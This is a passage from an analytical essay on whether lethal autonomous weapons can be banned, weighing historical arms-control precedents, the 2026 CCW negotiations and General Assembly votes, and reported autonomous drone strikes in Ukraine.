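Scharre and Lamberth argue that the success of past bans depended on whether states wanted a limit and whether they could make it work. Whether states want a limit depends on how horrible a weapon seems compared with its military value, and value usually weighs more. Whether the limit works depends on how clear it is, whether states can obey it and check that others do, and how many states must agree. Complete bans did better than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances. Enemies could keep to "no gas" even without talking to each other, while the rules on bombing left both sides arguing over what counted as a military target. The fear that an enemy would reply in kind mattered much more than a limit's legal form.

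Watts also found that states resist limits on weapons that are effective and already widespread. In *Autonomous weapons* (2016), he judged a widely ratified treaty unlikely in the near future, mainly because nobody yet knew how effective autonomous weapons would be.

The German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against lasers and mines, and concluded that its strategy was wrong. According to IFSH's summary, *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, their 2020 article argues that states cannot ban autonomous weapons as a category, so a treaty should instead require meaningful human control over targeting. They recommend arguing from human dignity rather than from the weapons' inability to tell soldiers from civilians, which better software might overcome. They also recommend contesting the CCW's consensus rule and pressing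 for a majority vote. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer calls regulation difficult but "imperative and feasible".

More recent work emphasises verification. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) favours arms control but concedes that it may fail, citing the biological weapons treaty as a warning. That treaty has no inspections, and the Soviet Union was building a large secret weapons programme when it signed.

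### The factors applied to autonomous weapons

Horror is a weaker reason to ban autonomous weapons than it was to ban gas or lasers. A person killed by an autonomous drone dies of an ordinary explosion, and the objection is to how the drone selected that person. Many people find this disturbing, but it is harder to photograph than a row of blinded soldiers. Scharre and Lamberth note that states did not fully grasp the horror of gas or nuclear weapons until someone used them. This is the best support in these studies for Hinton's view that nasty things must happen before a ban.

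The military value of autonomous weapons counts heavily against a ban. They can react faster than people and can keep working when an enemy jams the radio link to a pilot. They also spare lives on the side that uses them. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist who supports a ban, calls this their most obvious moral good in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Communications of the ACM. The war in Ukraine has settled some of Watts's uncertainty about how effective the weapons are, and the result makes a ban less likely.

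It is hard to draw a clear line because, as Wallach points out, armies can add autonomy to almost any weapon. A plain ban would also cover missile defences that already fire by themselves. The mine and cluster munition treaties suggest a solution, which is to state a simple prohibition and put the exceptions in the definitions. The cluster convention, for instance, still allows an Australian shell that releases two anti-tank munitions. A rule that no machine may select a human target would be fairly simple by that standard, though states would still argue about a drone that attacks an occupied truck. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015) draws the opposite lesson from mines and argues that detailed regulation would work better than a ban. The record is against this, since it was the CCW's detailed rules on mines that failed.

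Compliance with a ban on autonomous weapons would be very hard to check. Investigators can usually prove that someone laid a mine, but the difference between a piloted drone and an autonomous one may be a few lines of code, which an army could change after the inspectors had left. Scharre and Lamberth suggest banning all small armed drones, whatever their software, because other states can see a drone. That would solve the problem of checking, but neither Ukraine nor Russia would now agree to it. The 1899 ban on bullets that expand in the body has largely worked without inspections, but an army has little to gain by breaking it.

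A ban on autonomous weapons would also need the agreement of many states. The Outer Space Treaty needed mainly the United States and the Soviet Union, whereas dozens of countries and some armed groups can build drones from civilian parts. Controls on advanced chips, which few companies make, might reduce the number of states that must agree. They would help less if small drones can find their targets with cheap chips, as seems likely.

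### Limits of the comparison

All five factors therefore make a ban harder, though events could change how much horror the weapons provoke. But the method is weak, because researchers drew the factors from a few dozen attempts at arms control and then used them to explain the same attempts. Nobody has really tested them on new cases. How the cases are classified is also open to dispute. Scharre and Lamberth list the cluster convention as "generally successful" in their summary, but elsewhere describe it as less successful than the mine ban. They count the 1899 gas declaration as a failure, while *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons* mentions a more favorable view, that it helped delay the use of gas in the First World War.

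A list of attempted bans also leaves out weapons that nobody tried to ban. Gas caused less than 1 percent of the deaths in the First World War. Artillery caused far more, and no conference proposed to abolish it. Counting such weapons would make the link between harm and prohibition look much weaker. Lists of treaties can miss cases where a country held back without one. In the late 1970s, public protest stopped the United States from deploying neutron bombs in Europe, even though it had no agreement with Moscow.

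The most serious problem is that the weapons states banned early were probably the ones their armies wanted least. If so, the success of the laser protocol is weak evidence that an equally early ban would work on a weapon that armies want badly. Submarines and bombers are closer comparisons, and in both cases states stopped following the rules in the next major war.

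## The case for a ban now, and the talks and wars of 2026

None of the best-known advocates of an early ban seems to have answered Hinton's prediction directly. Stop Killer Robots has written about him as an ally, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, signed the same 2015 open letter as Hinton. These advocates reply instead to the more general view that states regulate a weapon only after it has done great harm.

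Some of them also want less than a complete ban. The ICRC wants a treaty that forbids autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people, and restricts the rest, according to a detailed Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). A missile-defence system that fires by itself could stay legal.

### The arguments for acting early

Human Rights Watch relies heavily on precedent, chiefly the blinding-laser protocol, though armies had little need of those lasers. It also argues that time is short. Its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published four days before November's treaty conference in Geneva, warned that failure there would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". In June, the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026) had urged states to use the same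 conference to start negotiating a protocol. By Ukraine's account, Russia had been testing such weapons over Zaporizhzhia since May, so the chance to prevent their development had already partly gone.

Russell regards autonomous drones as potential weapons of mass destruction because one person could launch thousands of them without needing a pilot for each, and they would cost far less than nuclear weapons. The 2017 short film *Slaughterbots*, which he helped to make, shows palm-sized drones hunting down students and politicians. According to the 2015 letter that he and Hinton signed, the weapons also need no rare materials and would soon reach the black market. If that is right, a ban after an atrocity would come too late, because software that has spread can't be tracked down and destroyed the way states could destroy their declared stocks of gas.

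The wreckage in Ukraine supports Russell's point about price. Investigators found that the Russian drones carried Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a civilian computer that costs a few hundred dollars. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Nvidia told the New York Times that it does not sell the part in Russia but cannot track what resellers do with it. This also weakens the case for a treaty, because a treaty could hardly keep such parts from anyone. But it might still stop arms companies from mass-producing finished weapons, and the killing Russell fears would take very large numbers of them.

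Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots also argue that a treaty can work without the great powers. Members would refuse to buy the weapons or help allies use them, companies would lose customers, and countries that stayed out would damage their reputations. The model is the treaties on mines and cluster munitions. But stigma did not stop the United States, which joined neither treaty, from sending Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. 日本時事新聞 also objects that if the United States, Russia, China and North Korea stayed out, a protocol would bind Japan but not restrict its neighbours' weapons. That objection is weaker for Ireland and New Zealand, which are both among the seven countries that asked for the fastest negotiations.

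### The case against a treaty

In a working paper of 4 November 2026, the United States argued for a non-binding text, which states could apply at once, without ratification, and revise as technology and military practice changed. It also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. But it proposed the slowest timetable, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031, which weakens its argument about speed. The seven countries wanted a draft protocol in 2027.

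Russia has argued in Geneva for years that the existing law of war is sufficient, that talk of a treaty is premature while states disagree about how to define the weapons, and that a machine may make fewer mistakes than a human operator. Israel has argued at earlier sessions that autonomy can help commanders obey the law and that existing law already covers the weapons. It prefers the CCW, where the need for consensus ensures that military needs are considered, to any forum where other states could outvote it.

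Existing law already requires commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive harm, whatever weapon they use. An army that releases a drone over a town breaks the law if the drone cannot tell the two apart. Some therefore claim that existing law is enough. The best reply is that a specific rule leaves less room for arguments like the one German lawyers made about gas, that the general rule against poison did not cover chlorine. A specific rule also applies to a commander who sincerely believes that the machine can tell soldiers from civilians.

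The objection that autonomous weapons are hard to define is weaker than it was. A group of government experts in Geneva has agreed on a description, and because the group works by consensus, Russia and the United States accepted it. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The September 2026 version excludes attacks in which a person decides the specific target and the timing. States can still argue about cases near that line, as they do under most treaties.

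Military need probably explains more of the resistance than any of the legal arguments. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes the countries with the technology as reluctant to accept restrictions. Ukraine could make the same argument and get more sympathy, because it is fighting a larger enemy that jams its radio links. Its situation led Hinton to call the question more complicated than he used to think.

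### Twelve years of talks

The CCW's members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. They held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up the formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A protocol on blinding lasers came nine years after the first proposal, but after twelve years of meetings on autonomous weapons, states had not begun to negotiate one.

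In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Guterres later repeated the deadline and called machines with the power to kill without human control "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant", in a statement WZDM quotes. The chair of the Geneva talks, Robert in den Bosch, conceded in 2026 that, realistically, states would miss the deadline, according to ThePrint. The UN and the Red Cross renewed their appeal that August, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

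On 4 September the experts adopted their report. They agreed that armies should use these weapons under responsible human command, limit the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack, and be able to shut the weapons down where feasible. They also agreed that people remain responsible for an attack. The ICRC objected that the group had mostly restated general principles and agreed on no prohibitions. A ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but did not make the final text.

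### The November conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres asked the conference in a video message for a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted one.

Løvold (2026), who openly favours a treaty, gives the fullest account of the bargaining in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Early in the week a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening delegates had put every operative part of it in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. At about two on Saturday morning the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three "elaborate" had replaced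 "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. Russia's head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind.

Some of this comes from informal talk at the conference, and the final document does not name the states that objected. But the conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, confirmed to AFP that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate", and AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weaker result to Russia.

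The final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11, gives the experts until 2028 to write an instrument "without prejudging its nature". They will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027. Their report must recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. This goes a little further than the 2023 instructions, recorded in CCW (2025), which required only "a set of elements of an instrument". Thöni thinks the work can settle which weapons the law forbids and which it regulates. But the group must adopt its recommendation by consensus, so either Russia or the United States can still block a protocol in 2028.

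Campaigners called the result watered down, and Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now pursue one elsewhere, as they did for mines and cluster munitions. The main producers would probably not join such a treaty.

### How many states want a treaty

Reports of the 2026 talks give several totals, which measure different things. The largest, 163, is the number of states that voted for a resolution on 29 October in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where all 193 UN members may vote. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the same figure. The resolution called on the CCW's members to move to negotiating an instrument, and a government could support that call while still preferring a non-binding instrument.

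The lower figure of 98 comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, which counted supporters halfway through the November conference. "Nearly 100" in The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) probably refers to the same group. The CCW has 128 members, so about three-quarters of them supported binding rules. The campaign has a reason to count generously, but nobody seems to dispute that a clear majority was in favor. The figure of nearly 130 in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) refers to the whole membership's acceptance of the experts' text, not to support for a treaty.

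The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The first three rows show the votes of the full Assembly, and the last shows the committee vote.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report on states' views |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Finish the draft elements, with a view to negotiations |
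| 2026 (committee) | 163 | 5 | 9 | Move to negotiations in the CCW |

Support held steady as the requests became more demanding, which is mildly encouraging for the campaigners, but the opposition became more powerful. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution and against those of 2025 and 2026. In 2026 Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus also voted no, and China abstained. Three of the six arms suppliers Hinton named in Stockholm therefore voted no that year, and one abstained. Britain and Sweden did not vote against the resolution, so producers are less united against regulation than he suggested.

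### What the drones decide for themselves

Most of the AI on drones in Ukraine only steers the drone over the last stretch to its target. A pilot picks the target on a video screen, and the software locks on and guides the drone to it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation published on 24 August, this was the only use of machine vision that had reached a large scale. A person still chooses the target, so these drones are not lethal autonomous weapons.

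The Russian drones that struck Zaporizhzhia on 6 July apparently chose their own final targets. An operator programmed each one to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and the drone used stored images of the terrain to stay on course. When it arrived, it searched for objects it had been trained to recognise, such as propane tanks. One drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

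The evidence comes mainly from Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. They say that the drones had cameras but no antennas for talking to an operator, that the group of about six sent no radio signals, and that the unencrypted computer held code listing the kinds of target to attack. The New York Times photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians.

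This is good evidence that Russia is flying drones without pilots. It is less conclusive about the drone that killed three people, because that drone's wreckage does not appear in the New York Times article. A drone flying to fixed coordinates might also have no antenna, so the evidence that these drones could choose targets is their code. The published accounts of that code come from Ukrainian experts, whose country has an obvious interest in publicising Russian crimes. The claim is probably true, but someone outside the war needs to examine it.

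It is also unclear whether the drone fits the definitions. Hinton's prediction is about weapons that choose people to kill, and this one was searching for propane tanks. The experts' description covers targets of any kind, but Russia could say that the attack falls outside it because a person chose both the target, a petrol station, and the time. A defender of existing law could add that a person also made the worst decision, to attack a petrol station in a city, and that this was probably illegal already. The strike gives little support to the argument that autonomy protects civilians, since the drone missed the tanks and killed bystanders.

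A less famous case may fit both definitions better. Toggweiler's *Ukraine*, an article for the Swiss news site Watson, reports that a Ukrainian unit killed Russian soldiers and destroyed a lorry with autonomous drones in a "test" two years earlier. If so, Ukraine killed people with such weapons before Russia did, though the report needs confirmation from outside the unit. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has also said that its forces are testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza found no reports of deaths there. In *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026), President Zelenskyy warns that AI could be leading decisions on the battlefield as soon as next year.

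### Whether the harm has begun, and whether it has changed minds

The kind of harm Hinton foresaw has probably begun, but not on the scale his comparison with poison gas implies. The deaths of three civilians and an unknown number of soldiers are very few in a war that has killed so many people by other means.

It is hard to find a government that changed its position because of these events. The experts agreed on their text eleven days after the New York Times report, but their mandate was about to run out and they had been working toward that session for three years. The October vote was almost the same as the previous year's. Russia, which had launched the drones, then refused even to promise negotiations. The clearest change by a great power was the American move from yes to no, but that came before the Zaporizhzhia strike, most likely because of a new government in Washington.

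This exposes a difficulty with Hinton's hope that atrocities may lead to a ban, because the public may not find out that a weapon chose its own target. It does not refute the hope, since nothing comparable to the gas attacks of the First World War has happened yet. At Ypres the soldiers could see the chlorine coming, and the world knew within days what Germany had done. In Zaporizhzhia seven weeks passed before the wider public learned that software might have chosen the target, and investigators needed access to the wreckage to establish even that possibility. After a much larger massacre, the army responsible could say that a pilot had been in control.
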